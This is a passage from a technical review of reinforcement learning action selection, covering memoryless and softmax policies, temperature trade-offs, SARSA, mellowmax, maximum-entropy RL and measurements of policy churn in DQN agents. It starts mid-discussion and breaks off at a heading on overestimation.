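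Memory is the better remedy where it is practical. Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, give the usual reason for doing without it, that methods which reconstruct the hidden state are "notoriously expensive". Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, but adds that memoryless policies often do fairly well in practice.

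### When the environment itself is uncertain

In the two-state task, the agent's sensors hide part of the state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows that limited training has the same effect on an agent that observes the full state. After an agent trains on 200 game levels, for example, its experience is still consistent with many different rules for how new levels behave. Two environments consistent with that experience can show the agent the same screen but require different actions.

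They call this situation an epistemic POMDP, the decision problem an agent faces when limited training leaves it unsure which of several possible environments it is in. The problem is defined using a probability distribution over environments given the training data, P(M|D). Each episode draws one environment M from this distribution and keeps it until the episode ends. The agent observes the state s but not M, so it sees only part of the problem's full state, (M, s).

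A policy's expected score in this constructed problem equals its expected score at test time, because both are the same average over possible environments. This holds only if the real environment is like a draw from the agent's starting beliefs, which nobody can check for a video game. The construction is useful mainly because it extends known results about hidden state to any agent with limited training. Those results are that the best policy generally uses memory and that the best memoryless policy is generally random.

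A policy that acts optimally in most of the candidate environments can still do badly on average. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or switch, for a reward of 1 per step in a likely environment and −c in an unlikely one. If the unlikely environment has a probability of 1% and c = 199, an agent that always switches averages −1 per step, although it acts optimally in 99% of cases. An agent that chooses between the two actions by coin flip averages −0.5.

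The action that is best on average may be suboptimal in every candidate environment. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 in the first of two equally likely environments and −2 in the second, and another action does the opposite. Each averages −0.5, so the agent should stay and receive 0, even though staying is not the best action in either environment. Greedy selection fails in both constructions because the Q-values describe a single guessed environment, and it would choose correctly if they were averages over the candidates. Averaging is not enough when the agent gets several attempts and learns something from each failure.

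### Guessing the same label again

Ghosh and colleagues built a task of this kind from FashionMNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each episode shows one picture, and the agent guesses its category. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 steps. The only difference from ordinary image classification is that the episode continues after a mistake.

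They trained a DQN on 10,000 of the pictures. To rule out poor exploration as an explanation, they first filled its replay buffer with every possible guess for every training picture. At test time, on new pictures, the trained agent either guessed the right category at once or repeated the same wrong guess at every later step.

The experiment compared the DQN with two other agents. One followed the DQN for its first guess and, if that failed, guessed uniformly among the ten labels from then on. The other used a classifier with the same network design and worked by elimination. It guessed the most likely label, then the next most likely, and never repeated a guess. If a picture might be a T-shirt or a coat and "T-shirt" is wrong, "coat" becomes more likely, so this agent guesses "coat" next. All three agents did equally well on the training pictures, but the plain DQN did worst on new ones.

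Under the task's rules, the DQN goes on to lose 20 points if its first guess is wrong. An agent that switches to uniform guessing loses 8.8 on average, and one that uses elimination loses at most 9. If the first guess were right for 80% of new pictures, the average scores would be −4 for the DQN, about −1.8 for the uniform guesser, and −1.8 or better for elimination. The two alternatives recognise clothes no better than the DQN, so the whole difference comes from what the agents do after a wrong first guess.

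However, both alternatives use memory, because the agent has to know that its first guess failed. Ghosh and colleagues did not include a softmax over the DQN's Q-values in this comparison, so their experiment measures how much the agent loses by repeating a mistake, but not how much of that loss a temperature would recover.

### The best memoryless guess

For an agent that cannot remember its failures, Ghosh and colleagues derive the best way to guess. Let p_y be the probability, given everything the agent knows, that label y is correct, and let π_y be the probability with which the agent guesses y at each step. If y is the correct label, the agent needs 1/π_y guesses on average. Over all labels, the expected number is

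G = Σ_y p_y/π_y.

Shifting a little probability from one label to another changes G in proportion to the difference between their values of p_y/π_y². At the minimum there is nothing left to gain from any shift, so p_y/π_y² must be the same for every label. That gives

π_y = √p_y / Σ_z √p_z, with G = (Σ_z √p_z)².

Suppose the agent gives one label a probability of 0.91 and each of the nine others 0.01. The square roots of the ten probabilities add up to 0.954 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.854, and squaring this sum gives 3.4 expected guesses.

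| Rule | Chance of guessing the top label | Expected guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 100% | 1 in 91% of cases, no end in the other 9% |
| Uniform | 10% | 10 |
| In proportion to p | 91% | 10 |
| In proportion to √p | 51% | 3.4 |
| Elimination, with memory | 100% at first | 1.45 |

Sampling in proportion to p takes exactly as long on average as choosing uniformly at random. Each unlikely label comes up once in a hundred guesses on average, so the agent needs an average of 100 guesses in the 9% of cases where one of them is correct, and these cases add 9 to the overall average. Sampling in proportion to the square root of p finds unlikely labels sooner, but takes longer when the likely label is correct. It still needs more than twice as many guesses as elimination because it doesn't remember which guesses have failed.

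Several fields arrived at this rule separately. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, derived it for an agent that repeats whole episodes until it succeeds. In their simplest example, a cookie is hidden in one of two jars, and someone who always opens the same jar may never find it. If the left jar has the cookie with probability 0.8, someone following the rule opens that jar two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. In information theory, *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (2020) credits Sundaresan with the same distribution and minimum. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, applied the idea to choosing people for secondary security screening. Schneier on Security's *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling* (2010)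 quotes an abstract that gives the result in the table, that screening in proportion to prior probability is no more efficient than uniform sampling.

The rule still works fairly well when the agent is somewhat overconfident. If the top label is correct only 55% of the time and the others 5% each, an agent that guesses as if the top label were correct 91% of the time needs 9.4 guesses on average, compared with 7.6 for the best possible memoryless policy. The greedy agent never finishes in 45% of these cases.

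The √p rule is more sensitive to discounting. It assumes that every wrong guess carries the same penalty however late it comes, which means γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, the best memoryless policy for the original ten labels guesses the top one 56% of the time, close to the √p figure. At γ = 0.9 it guesses that label 97.5% of the time, and below about 0.895 it is greedy. Discounting limits the total penalty for never finishing to 1/(1−γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9, and with a 9% chance of failure the agent does best to accept that risk. Whether greedy selection is a mistake here therefore depends on whether the discounted total is the designer's goal, and for someone who wants the agent to finish the task, it usually is not.

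### Randomness in the wrong places

Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, remarks that a random guesser eventually names the right label, while a wrong deterministic policy never does. Rahme argues that an agent's randomness should reflect its uncertainty, not that the agent should act randomly everywhere. Ghosh and colleagues prove how badly an agent can perform when its randomness doesn't reflect its uncertainty.

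The proof uses a binary tree. The agent starts at the top and goes left or right at each of n levels. The reward is at the far left of the bottom row in one possible environment and at the far right in the other, and the two are equally likely. Any other place in the bottom row sends the agent back to the top with no reward. A deterministic memoryless agent reaches the same place every time, so with probability at least one half, it never reaches the reward.

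The best memoryless policy picks left or right with equal probability at the top of the tree, then always goes left in the left half and right in the right half. Each descent succeeds with probability one half, so the agent needs two descents on average. If the agent also takes the wrong branch 10% of the time at every level below the first, it needs an average of about 15 descents in a tree with 20 levels and about 68,000 in a tree with 100 levels.

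Ghosh and colleagues show that, for any fixed minimum of randomness an agent must keep in every state, a deep enough tree removes almost all of the advantage that the best memoryless policy has over uniformly random moves. Softmax selection at a fixed temperature falls under this result when the Q-values are bounded, because every action's probability then has a fixed minimum. The tree is an extreme case, with one state that needs a coin flip and a long run of states that need no randomness. A maze has both kinds of state in less extreme proportions, and Ghosh and colleagues describe a good maze agent as one that acts deterministically in mazes like those from training and explores at random in unfamiliar ones.

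### Why the Q-values do not say where to randomise

Eysenbach and Levine connect the √p rule to softmax selection. If each action's score is ½ log p, then exp(½ log p) = √p, so a softmax at τ = 1 gives the optimal memoryless policy. From this they argue that methods which reward randomness during training may be solving a problem with an uncertain goal. They acknowledge that the argument does not specify where such a score would come from. The score has to be based on the logarithm of a belief, whereas a Q-value is an amount of reward.

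The difference between two Q-values measures how much more return one action gives than the other, assuming the values are right. In the clothing task, the correct label for a training picture has a Q-value of 0 and every other label has a Q-value of −1, because a wrong guess gives a reward of −1 and the agent can then guess correctly. The action gap is therefore 1 for every picture, however hard it is to recognise. A softmax at τ = 0.44 turns that gap into odds of 9.5 to 1, which matches the √p rule for probabilities of 0.91 and 0.01. But it gives the same odds for any new picture on which the network's outputs for two labels differ by 1, even if those labels are actually equally likely. The gaps also change with the reward scale and the discount factor, which are unrelated to how much the agent knows.

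How much an agent should randomise depends on the size of the gap between its Q-values relative to their likely error. Suppose two learned values differ by 0.02 and the agent had no prior expectation about which action was better. In a familiar state, where each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.005, the ranking is wrong with a probability of about 0.2%. In an unfamiliar state, where the standard deviation is 0.1, that probability is 44%. Softmax selection at τ = 0.01 takes the lower-rated action 12% of the time in both states, which is far too often in the familiar one and too seldom in the unfamiliar one. A single temperature can stand in for uncertainty only if the errors are about the same size in every state, but they tend to be larger in unfamiliar states. An estimate of the error therefore has to come from something other than the Q-values. LEEP,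 the algorithm proposed by Ghosh and colleagues, gets it from the disagreement among several policies trained on different samples of the levels.

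## Theory: what a temperature repairs and what it costs

Softmax selection doesn't account for how uncertain each Q-value is, but it limits how much a small error can change an agent's behaviour. In the earlier three-action example, errors of 0.011 in opposite directions reverse the order of the top two estimates. A greedy agent's probability of taking the best action then drops from 100% to zero, while under softmax at τ = 0.1 it drops from 54.8% to 49.3%.

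### Small errors and large ones

Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that if no Q-value changes by more than δ, no action's probability changes by more than δ/(2τ), and that the constant 1/2 cannot be made smaller. In the example this limit is 5.5 percentage points, almost exactly the shift that occurs. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the ratio between the old and new probabilities. Its proof is for τ = 1, but dividing the Q-values by τ extends the result to any temperature, so errors of up to δ multiply or divide an action's probability by at most exp(2δ/τ). For δ = 0.011 this factor is 1.25 at τ = 0.1 and 9 at τ = 0.01. A temperature far below the size of the errors therefore does very little to smooth out their effect.

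Softmax behaves more steadily than greedy selection, but it can easily lose more over many states. In the example, greedy selection loses nothing when the estimates are right and 0.02 when they cross, while softmax loses 0.011 and 0.012 respectively. In the earlier case of two actions with a gap of 0.1 and equally large noise, greedy selection picked the worse action in 24% of states, whereas softmax at τ = 0.1 picks it 32% of the time. The advantage of softmax is that it does not repeat a mistake on every visit to a state, which is how it gets out of loops.

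A temperature helps much less with a large overestimate, because softmax responds to a difference between Q-values in the same way whether the difference is real or comes from error. Suppose one action is worth 1.0 and another is worth 0.5, but the network rates the second at 1.5. Softmax at τ = 0.1 takes the worse action 99.3% of the time. Raising τ to 0.5 reduces this to 73%, but at that temperature the agent would take the worse action 27% of the time even if the network had rated both correctly.

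The same holds for the 17 rarely tried actions in the earlier example, whose highest estimate averaged 1.26, compared with 1.0 for the well-tested action. At those two values and τ = 0.1, the well-tested action gets at most 7% of the probability, and the other 16 actions reduce its share further.

### The price of each random choice

How much a softmax draw can lose, measured in the Q-values it uses, follows from the formula for its probabilities. Let Z be the sum of exp(Q(b)/τ) over all actions b. Taking logarithms of π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ)/Z gives

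Q(a) = τ ln π(a) + τ ln Z.

Averaging both sides over the agent's choices turns the left side into the average Q-value and the right side into τ ln Z − τH. Here H = −Σ_a π(a) ln π(a) is the entropy, a measure of how random the choice is. Since Z includes the term for the best action, τ ln Z is at least as large as the highest Q-value. Hence

max_a Q(a) − Σ_a π(a) Q(a) ≤ τH ≤ τ ln n,

because the entropy of a choice among n actions cannot exceed ln n. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* proves the bound in this way.

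At τ = 0.1 the limit is 0.07 for two actions and 0.29 for eighteen. The actual worst case, found by maximising the loss over all possible Q-values, is smaller, at 0.28τ for two actions and 1.46τ for eighteen. With eighteen actions, it occurs when the other seventeen are each about 2.5τ worse than the best. The loss is smaller when those actions are much worse than that, because the agent rarely takes them, or much closer to the best, because taking one loses little value.

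The τ ln n bound measures loss according to the learned values. Errors in those values can add as much as 2δ to the true loss, as with greedy selection, so the true loss is at most 2δ + τ ln n per step and (2δ + τ ln n)/(1−γ) in total. Any temperature above zero therefore raises the worst-case bound. To keep the randomness term from exceeding the error term, τ should be at most 2δ/ln n, which is about 1.4δ for four actions and 0.7δ for eighteen.

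Bounds are a poor guide to whether randomness helps in a given task, though. In the earlier single-state task, one action gave a reward of 0.02 and the other gave nothing, and both led back to the same state. Suppose errors of 0.0105 make the estimated value of the unrewarded action higher by 0.001. At γ = 0.99, a greedy agent then gets a return of 0, and an agent using softmax at τ = 0.01 gets 0.95. With exact values, the greedy agent gets 2 and the softmax agent gets 1.76. Compared with greedy selection, softmax therefore loses 0.24 in return when the network is right and gains 0.95 when it is wrong.

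### How slips accumulate

The average loss per step can be tiny even when the agent is almost certain to make a fatal mistake at some point. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action and a fatal one at every step, and the fatal action's Q-value is 1.0 lower. Softmax at temperature τ takes the fatal action with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)), so the chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 steps is 1 − (1−p)^1000.

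| Temperature | Chance per step | Chance within 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.0000002% | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 4.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.13% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 0.67% | 99.9% |

Doubling the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the chance of choosing a fatal action at each step by almost 150, because τ appears inside an exponential. More fatal actions also raise the risk. If 17 of 18 actions are fatal and all have the same gap, the chance of dying within 1,000 steps at τ = 0.1 is 54%. ε-greedy selection is riskier because its random choices don't depend on the gap. With two actions, even ε = 0.001 gives a 39% chance of death within 1,000 steps.

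The discounted return understates how much total reward softmax sampling loses. If survival gives a reward of 0.01 per step, death gives nothing and ends the episode, and γ = 0.99, the gap between the Q-values is exactly 1.0. At τ = 0.2, the softmax agent's discounted return is 0.6, compared with 1.0 for a perfect agent. Over 1,000 steps, however, its undiscounted return averages 1.5, compared with 10 for a perfect agent. At τ = 0.1, the softmax agent averages 9.8.

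The temperature τ must be high enough for the agent to leave loops but low enough to make fatal slips rare. To leave a loop, the agent must sometimes override a wrong preference, which value errors can make almost as large as 2δ. It overrides a preference of 2δ about once in 8 visits at τ = δ, but only about once in 22,000 at τ = δ/5. To keep the chance of a fatal slip in 1,000 steps below about 1%, the learned gap must be at least 11.5τ. Errors can shrink that gap by 2δ, so τ = δ is safe only where the true gap is at least about 13.5δ.

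A useful temperature is therefore close to the size of the errors and at most about a tenth of the gaps that matter. If the errors are nearly as large as those gaps, no temperature meets both conditions.

### Forgiving states and critical states

The two conditions can also conflict when they apply to different states. Suppose the network gives a wrong move in a hazard-free maze a Q-value 0.5 higher than the right move's, and later in the same episode the agent spends 1,000 steps where the fatal action above is available. At τ = 0.1, the agent needs about 149 visits on average to take the right move in the maze. At τ = 0.2, it needs about 13, but it almost certainly dies during the later 1,000 steps.

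*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes critical states of this kind in control problems such as flying a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone. At a series of moments, only a narrow range of actions keeps the drone under control, and the others lead to states from which it cannot recover.

At a fixed temperature, softmax also becomes more random farther from the reward, because discounting shrinks the differences between Q-values. In the earlier task with a single reward of 1 at a distant goal and γ = 0.9, suppose the agent can either move closer or waste a move at each step. These actions are worth 1 and 0.9 when the agent is one move from the goal, but 0.0057 and 0.0052 when it is fifty moves away. Softmax at τ = 0.01 takes the right action 99.995% of the time at one move but only 51% of the time at fifty, where it acts almost at random even though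 every Q-value is exact.

One remedy is to rescale the Q-values in each state so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 before applying softmax. The reward scale then no longer matters. In the goal example, an agent using a temperature of 0.2 on the rescaled values takes the right action 99.3% of the time at every distance.

But rescaling removes the absolute size of the differences between Q-values. With two actions, the rescaled values are always 1 and 0, so the agent takes the lower-rated action 0.67% of the time, whether its Q-value is lower by 0.001 or 1,000. Softmax is then equivalent to ε-greedy selection with ε = 0.013. The agent favors the higher-rated action just as strongly when the values differ only by noise as when one action is clearly better, and a larger gap doesn't make it less likely to take a fatal action.

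With more actions, one very bad action can also change the choice among the others. If the Q-values are 1.00, 0.98 and 0.50, a rescaled temperature of 0.1 gives the third action a probability of 0.003%. Adding a fourth action worth −10 widens the range of Q-values from 0.5 to 11 and raises the third action's probability to 24%.

Dividing every Q-value by one number for the whole task, such as the typical range across many states, avoids both problems. It also makes it easier to reuse a temperature across tasks with different reward scales, but it does not resolve the conflict between forgiving and critical states.

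Temperatures can also vary with experience. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, analyse a training rule that sets the temperature in each state to C/ln n, where n is the number of visits to that state and C is a scaling term for that state. The agent becomes greedier in states it has visited often but still tries every action infinitely often. Counting visits to each state, like storing Q-values in a table, is impractical for video games.

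### Values learned for a different agent

Q* is the expected return if all play after the current action is optimal, so even exact Q*-values are wrong for an agent that samples its actions. Softmax selection over n actions at temperature τ has an expected loss of at most τ ln n per step, so Q* overstates an action's value under this policy by at most γτ ln n/(1−γ). With 18 actions and γ = 0.99, this bound is 29 at τ = 0.1 and 0.29 at τ = 0.001. The overstatement differs between states, and it can make a risky route look better than a safe one.

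Cliff walking is the standard illustration. In the version from University of British Columbia lecture slides (2021), an agent crosses a grid from a start to a goal and receives a reward of −1 for each move. Stepping into the cliff region gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge, and Q-learning gives this route the highest value because the learning target assumes greedy choices from the next step on.

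Suppose the route passes ten cliff squares and the agent makes a uniformly random one of four moves 10% of the time. It then has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each square, or a 22% chance of falling during the crossing. These falls lower the average return by more than 22 points, while walking one row further from the edge adds only two moves.

SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, learns values that include the agent's own slips. Its target replaces the maximum over next actions with the Q-value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

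Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ].

In Zhong's cliff-walking experiments (*Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*), SARSA tended to choose a path away from the edge, which reduced the risk but took more steps. In another small task, from the British Columbia slides, an agent that is greedy 80% of the time learns through SARSA to avoid a state where it might receive −100.

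Singh and colleagues credit John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, and the textbook writers Sutton and Barto with identifying that exploration can change which action is best. They give an example with three states and γ = 0.9. In one state, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9 if the agent is greedy afterwards. If half of its later moves are exploratory, going left becomes the better action in the same environment, worth 58.8 compared with 58.6 for going right, because an action further along on the right carries a penalty.

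The reverse mismatch occurs when an agent learns through SARSA with frequent random moves and then acts greedily in the test. It will take detours around cliffs it would no longer fall from. An agent should therefore learn the values of the policy it will use in the test, which for a softmax agent is its own softmax policy. A very low temperature makes the mismatch small but does little about loops.

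### Softmax inside learning

Learning the values of a softmax policy is also difficult because the policy changes with the values. Asadi and Littman (2017), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, ran SARSA with softmax selection on a task with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98. At a temperature of about 0.06, the estimates never settled. The equations for the values had two solutions, and random updates moved the estimates back and forth between them.

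The cause is that a softmax-weighted average can change by more than any of the values in it. At τ = 0.1, two actions with Q-values of 1.00 and 0.76 have a weighted average of 0.980. Raising the first value by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 increases the average by 0.012, to 0.992, because the better action is worth more and the agent also takes it more often. Discounting by γ = 0.98 still leaves the change above 0.01, so an error can grow as it passes from one state to the next. The maximum, by contrast, never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. This property, called non-expansion, guarantees a single solution.

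Asadi and Littman proposed the mellowmax operator, which has the same property:

mm_ω(Q) = (1/ω) ln[ (1/n) Σ_a exp(ωQ(a)) ].

If no Q-value rises by more than d, no exponential grows by more than a factor of exp(ωd), so mellowmax rises by at most d. Mellowmax is close to the maximum Q-value when ω is large and close to the plain average when ω is near zero. It produces a value but no action probabilities, so Asadi and Littman choose the most random policy whose average Q-value equals that value. This policy is also a softmax, but the algorithm solves for its temperature separately in each state. The temperature comes from a condition for stable learning and doesn't depend on how accurate the Q-values are.

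*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) makes the same separation in its analysis of large populations of agents. Its bound on how much the Q-values change does not depend on the temperature, which enters the analysis only when a softmax turns those values into a policy.

Instability seems uncommon. Asadi and Littman tested repeated updates with the ordinary softmax average on 200 randomly generated tasks. The updates failed to settle within 1,000 iterations in 8 tasks, and they found more than one solution in 3. Updates with mellowmax always settled. In a taxi task with several passengers, SARSA rarely delivered everyone with ε-greedy selection and did far better with softmax or mellowmax. This instability cannot occur at test time, because the Q-values no longer change.

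Lowering the temperature during learning is another way to restore convergence. Singh and colleagues prove that tabular SARSA converges to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action but becomes greedy in the limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* proves a similar result for updates that use a softmax average. If the temperature stays fixed, the remaining error is at most τ ln n/(1−γ), which is the one-step error bound τ ln n summed over all future steps with discounting.

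A softmax average in the learning target can also improve the values that a greedy agent later uses. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so it reduces overestimation. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (Song, Parr and Carin, 2019) tested this on six Atari games by replacing only the maximum in the DQN target with a softmax average. Action selection remained ε-greedy, so the softmax was not used for exploration. Test scores rose in all six games, most strikingly in Asterix, where the average rose from 197 to 8,868.

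They made the same change to double DQN, a variant that already reduces overestimation by using one network to select the next action and another to evaluate it. The table lists average scores over five runs, with their inverse temperatures converted to τ.

| Temperature in the target | Q*bert | Asterix | Seaquest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12,069 | 3,477 | 272 |
| 0.2 | 11,049 | 10,266 | 2,701 |
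| 0.1 | 11,191 | 6,588 | 6,254 |
| 0 (the maximum) | 10,578 | 5,524 | 5,695 |

The best temperature differs from game to game. At τ = 1, the softmax average is so far below the maximum that it can cause underestimation, as Song and colleagues observed in Asterix. Their results support using a softmax in training but do not show that the trained agent should sample its actions, and the agent in these experiments did not choose its actions by softmax.

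### When randomness is part of the goal

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for random behaviour to the objective. The agent maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t + τH_t ) ],

where H_t is the entropy of its choice at step t. For this objective, softmax selection is exactly optimal. If Q(a) includes the expected future bonuses, then for any policy π

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) + τH(π) = τ ln Z − τ KL(π‖softmax).

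The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise, so the left side is largest when π is the softmax policy. The temperature is no longer a free choice at test time, because it is the weight on entropy in the learning objective. Applying the same softmax to an ordinary DQN's values does not solve this problem, since those values contain no entropy bonuses.

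Zhang and colleagues show that the optimal policy for this objective can be far from the one that earns the most reward. In their small example, an action is any number from −1 to 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and the rest lead to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent therefore earns the most by choosing the good state and then an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

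With an entropy weight of 1, the bad state has the higher value. A uniform choice over an interval of length L has an entropy of ln L, so acting precisely in the good state is worth about 1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61, and acting completely at random in the bad state is worth about −1 + ln 2 = −0.31. Ignoring discounting, the good state has the higher value once the entropy weight falls below about 0.87. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, learned to choose the bad state, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Zhang and colleagues use as the comparison without a maximum-entropy objective, learned to choose the good one.

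More training would not help SAC here, because the bad state scores higher under its objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding suitable states to any task can make the maximum-entropy policy in a chosen state arbitrarily bad without changing the truly best policy. In their quadrotor task, SAC learned to follow a path under simplified physics but always failed under a more realistic model, where PPO succeeded. SAC does well on many standard benchmarks where exploration and robustness matter more than precision, so they do not conclude that entropy bonuses are unsuitable for control in general.

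### How greedy to be when values are noisy

A temperature would be easier to justify if it followed from the size of the errors. *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making* (2020) argued that a policy based on current value estimates should take their errors into account. Oren and colleagues derive a rule that does so for updating a policy during training. It starts from the shrunken advantages described earlier. Here Â(a) is an action's estimated advantage before shrinking, σ(a) is the standard deviation of its error, and v is the expected spread of true advantages. The new policy π′ maximises the average shrunken advantage minus λ KL(π′‖π), a penalty for moving away from the current policy π. The solution is

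π′(a) ∝ π(a) exp( Â(a)/η(a) ), with η(a) = λ(1 + σ(a)²/v²).

The quantity η(a) acts as a separate temperature for each action and rises with the noise in that action's estimate. In the earlier example, the well-tested action had an estimated advantage of 0.1 and the poorly tested one 0.3. If the current policy takes them equally often and λ = 0.05, the new rule gives the poorly tested action 31% of the probability, compared with 98% under an ordinary softmax at τ = 0.05. If the noise is the same for every action, η is constant and the rule becomes an ordinary softmax update weighted by the current policy.

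On 20 grid environments, Oren and colleagues computed exact values, added noise of known size and compared several update rules. Their rule outperformed greedy updates, fixed-temperature updates and versions of both that subtracted a penalty for uncertainty. In 9-by-9 Go, it raised the Elo rating of Gumbel AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines search with a neural network, by 108 points. The gain over the original program was 277 points when the network also had an extra output that predicted Q-values.

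The derivation assumes unbiased Gaussian errors that are independent across actions, and it needs an estimate of σ. It also replaces each uncertain advantage with its average to keep the math tractable. The resulting policy is random because of λ, the penalty for departing from the current policy; the noise only changes how much weight each estimate gets. As λ approaches zero, the rule always takes the action with the highest shrunken advantage, however noisy the estimates are.

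## Measurements of value errors and unstable choices in trained networks

Matching the temperature to the size of the value errors, δ, requires knowing δ, which nobody can compute for a video game. Researchers have measured related quantities, such as how often a network's greedy action changes during training and how far its predictions exceed the returns the agent later receives. The studies below show how unreliable the values behind a greedy choice can be. None of them compared ways of picking actions using the same trained network, so they don't establish whether softmax selection would score higher.

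### How often the greedy action changes

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared a network's policy before and after a single training update. For a state s, they define the change from policy π to policy π′ as

W = ½ Σ_a |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|,

which is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others. For greedy policies, W is 1 if the argmax changes and 0 if it doesn't, so its average over many states is the share of states whose greedy action changed. Schaul and colleagues measured this share on states drawn from the agent's stored experience.

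"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" (Schaul et al., 2022) reports results for two agents trained on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. One was double DQN, and the other was a variant of R2D2, which has a larger network with memory across steps and learns from much bigger batches. On average, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for double DQN and 6% for R2D2. A double DQN update uses only 32 stored transitions, so nearly all the affected states were outside the batch.

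Schaul and colleagues call the rapid change in greedy actions during training "policy churn". They asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured figure is about one. Over the ten million updates of a full training run, the greedy action changes about a million times in the average state. By contrast, a network learning to classify handwritten digits changes its label for the average picture about ten times.

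Churn continues after the agent has stopped improving. In Pong, where play was arguably already optimal, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. Many of these changes must therefore have little or no effect on the score. For example, a move has no effect while a game character is falling. In Catch, a toy game small enough for exact calculation, late churn concentrated in states where the true action gap was zero. The churn rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the greedy action is wrong, since it could be high in an agent that plays perfectly and would be zero in one that makes the same mistake after every update.

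Churn shows how arbitrary a frozen greedy policy can be. Two copies of a double DQN network saved one update apart disagree on the best action in roughly one state in eleven, and which copy the agent uses at test time depends only on when training stopped.

Churn may also hide loops during training. Double DQN makes one update every 16 game frames. If each state's greedy action had a 9% chance of changing at each update, the choice at any one state in a loop would change after about 11 updates on average, or three seconds of play. Once training ends, the greedy action in each state is fixed, so a loop that lasts for seconds in training could fill a whole test episode. This is an inference from the churn rate, since Schaul and colleagues did not count loops. The three-second estimate is too short for states where the network strongly prefers the wrong action.

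### What causes churn

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations by changing one part of the training set-up at a time.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several actions do the same thing | Offer all 18 actions in every game | Little change in churn; most switches were between actions that are not equivalent |
| Small action gaps | Use advantage learning, which lowers the values of worse actions | Churn fell substantially |
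| Training data that keep changing | Fix the data distribution partway through training | Churn stayed high |
| Targets that keep changing | Also replace the targets with returns actually achieved | Churn stayed high |
| A deep network | Freeze every layer except the last | Churn fell dramatically |

One proposed explanation is that churn needs both noisy updates and a non-linear network, in which any update can change the values of all states and actions. The advantage-learning result agrees with the earlier theory about action gaps, but it does not show that the remaining choices are right more often.

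*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes how training a network on one state-action pair changes its Q-values for others. If the network's estimate for the trained pair differs from the target by e, the Q-value of another pair changes by approximately αke, where α is the learning rate and k is the dot product of the network's gradients at the two pairs. When the same weights affect both values, k is large and the second value changes even if it was already correct. Later targets are computed from the changed values, so the changes can compound. In a simplified version of Breakout, Tang and Berseth found that both the drift in Q-values and the share of changed greedy actions grew as updates accumulated.

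### Whether churn helps

Schaul and colleagues argue that churn helps agents explore, because a greedy agent whose preferences keep changing tries many different things and follows each preference for several steps instead of making isolated random moves. They tested this with double DQN by switching off random moves and churn separately. They removed the random moves by setting ε to 0 after the first 2% of training. They removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour by letting it act with the delayed copy of the network, which changes only every 120,000 frames.

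The agent still learned well in many games with churn and no random moves. It did worse in some games with random moves and little churn, and its performance collapsed in most games with neither. These results concern the collection of training data, so they do not imply that a finished agent should act randomly. Schaul and colleagues also note that churn probably favours actions the network already rates as nearly best, and that some games may need the indiscriminate moves of ε-greedy selection to get the agent unstuck.

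Tang and Berseth treat churn as a defect. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss for changing the Q-values of a separate batch of states. On MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, the penalty reduced churn and improved double DQN's scores, most clearly in Asterix and Seaquest.

The two findings are compatible. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent kept most of the exploration benefit of churn when its acting network was refreshed only about every 1,000 updates, so ordinary training produces far more churn than exploration needs. They also removed churn only from the agent's behaviour and left its learning rule alone, while Tang and Berseth changed the learning itself. More recently, *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) used the change in an agent's behaviour to measure how unsettled its learning problem is, without trying to explain or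 reduce that change.

### How to measure overestimation

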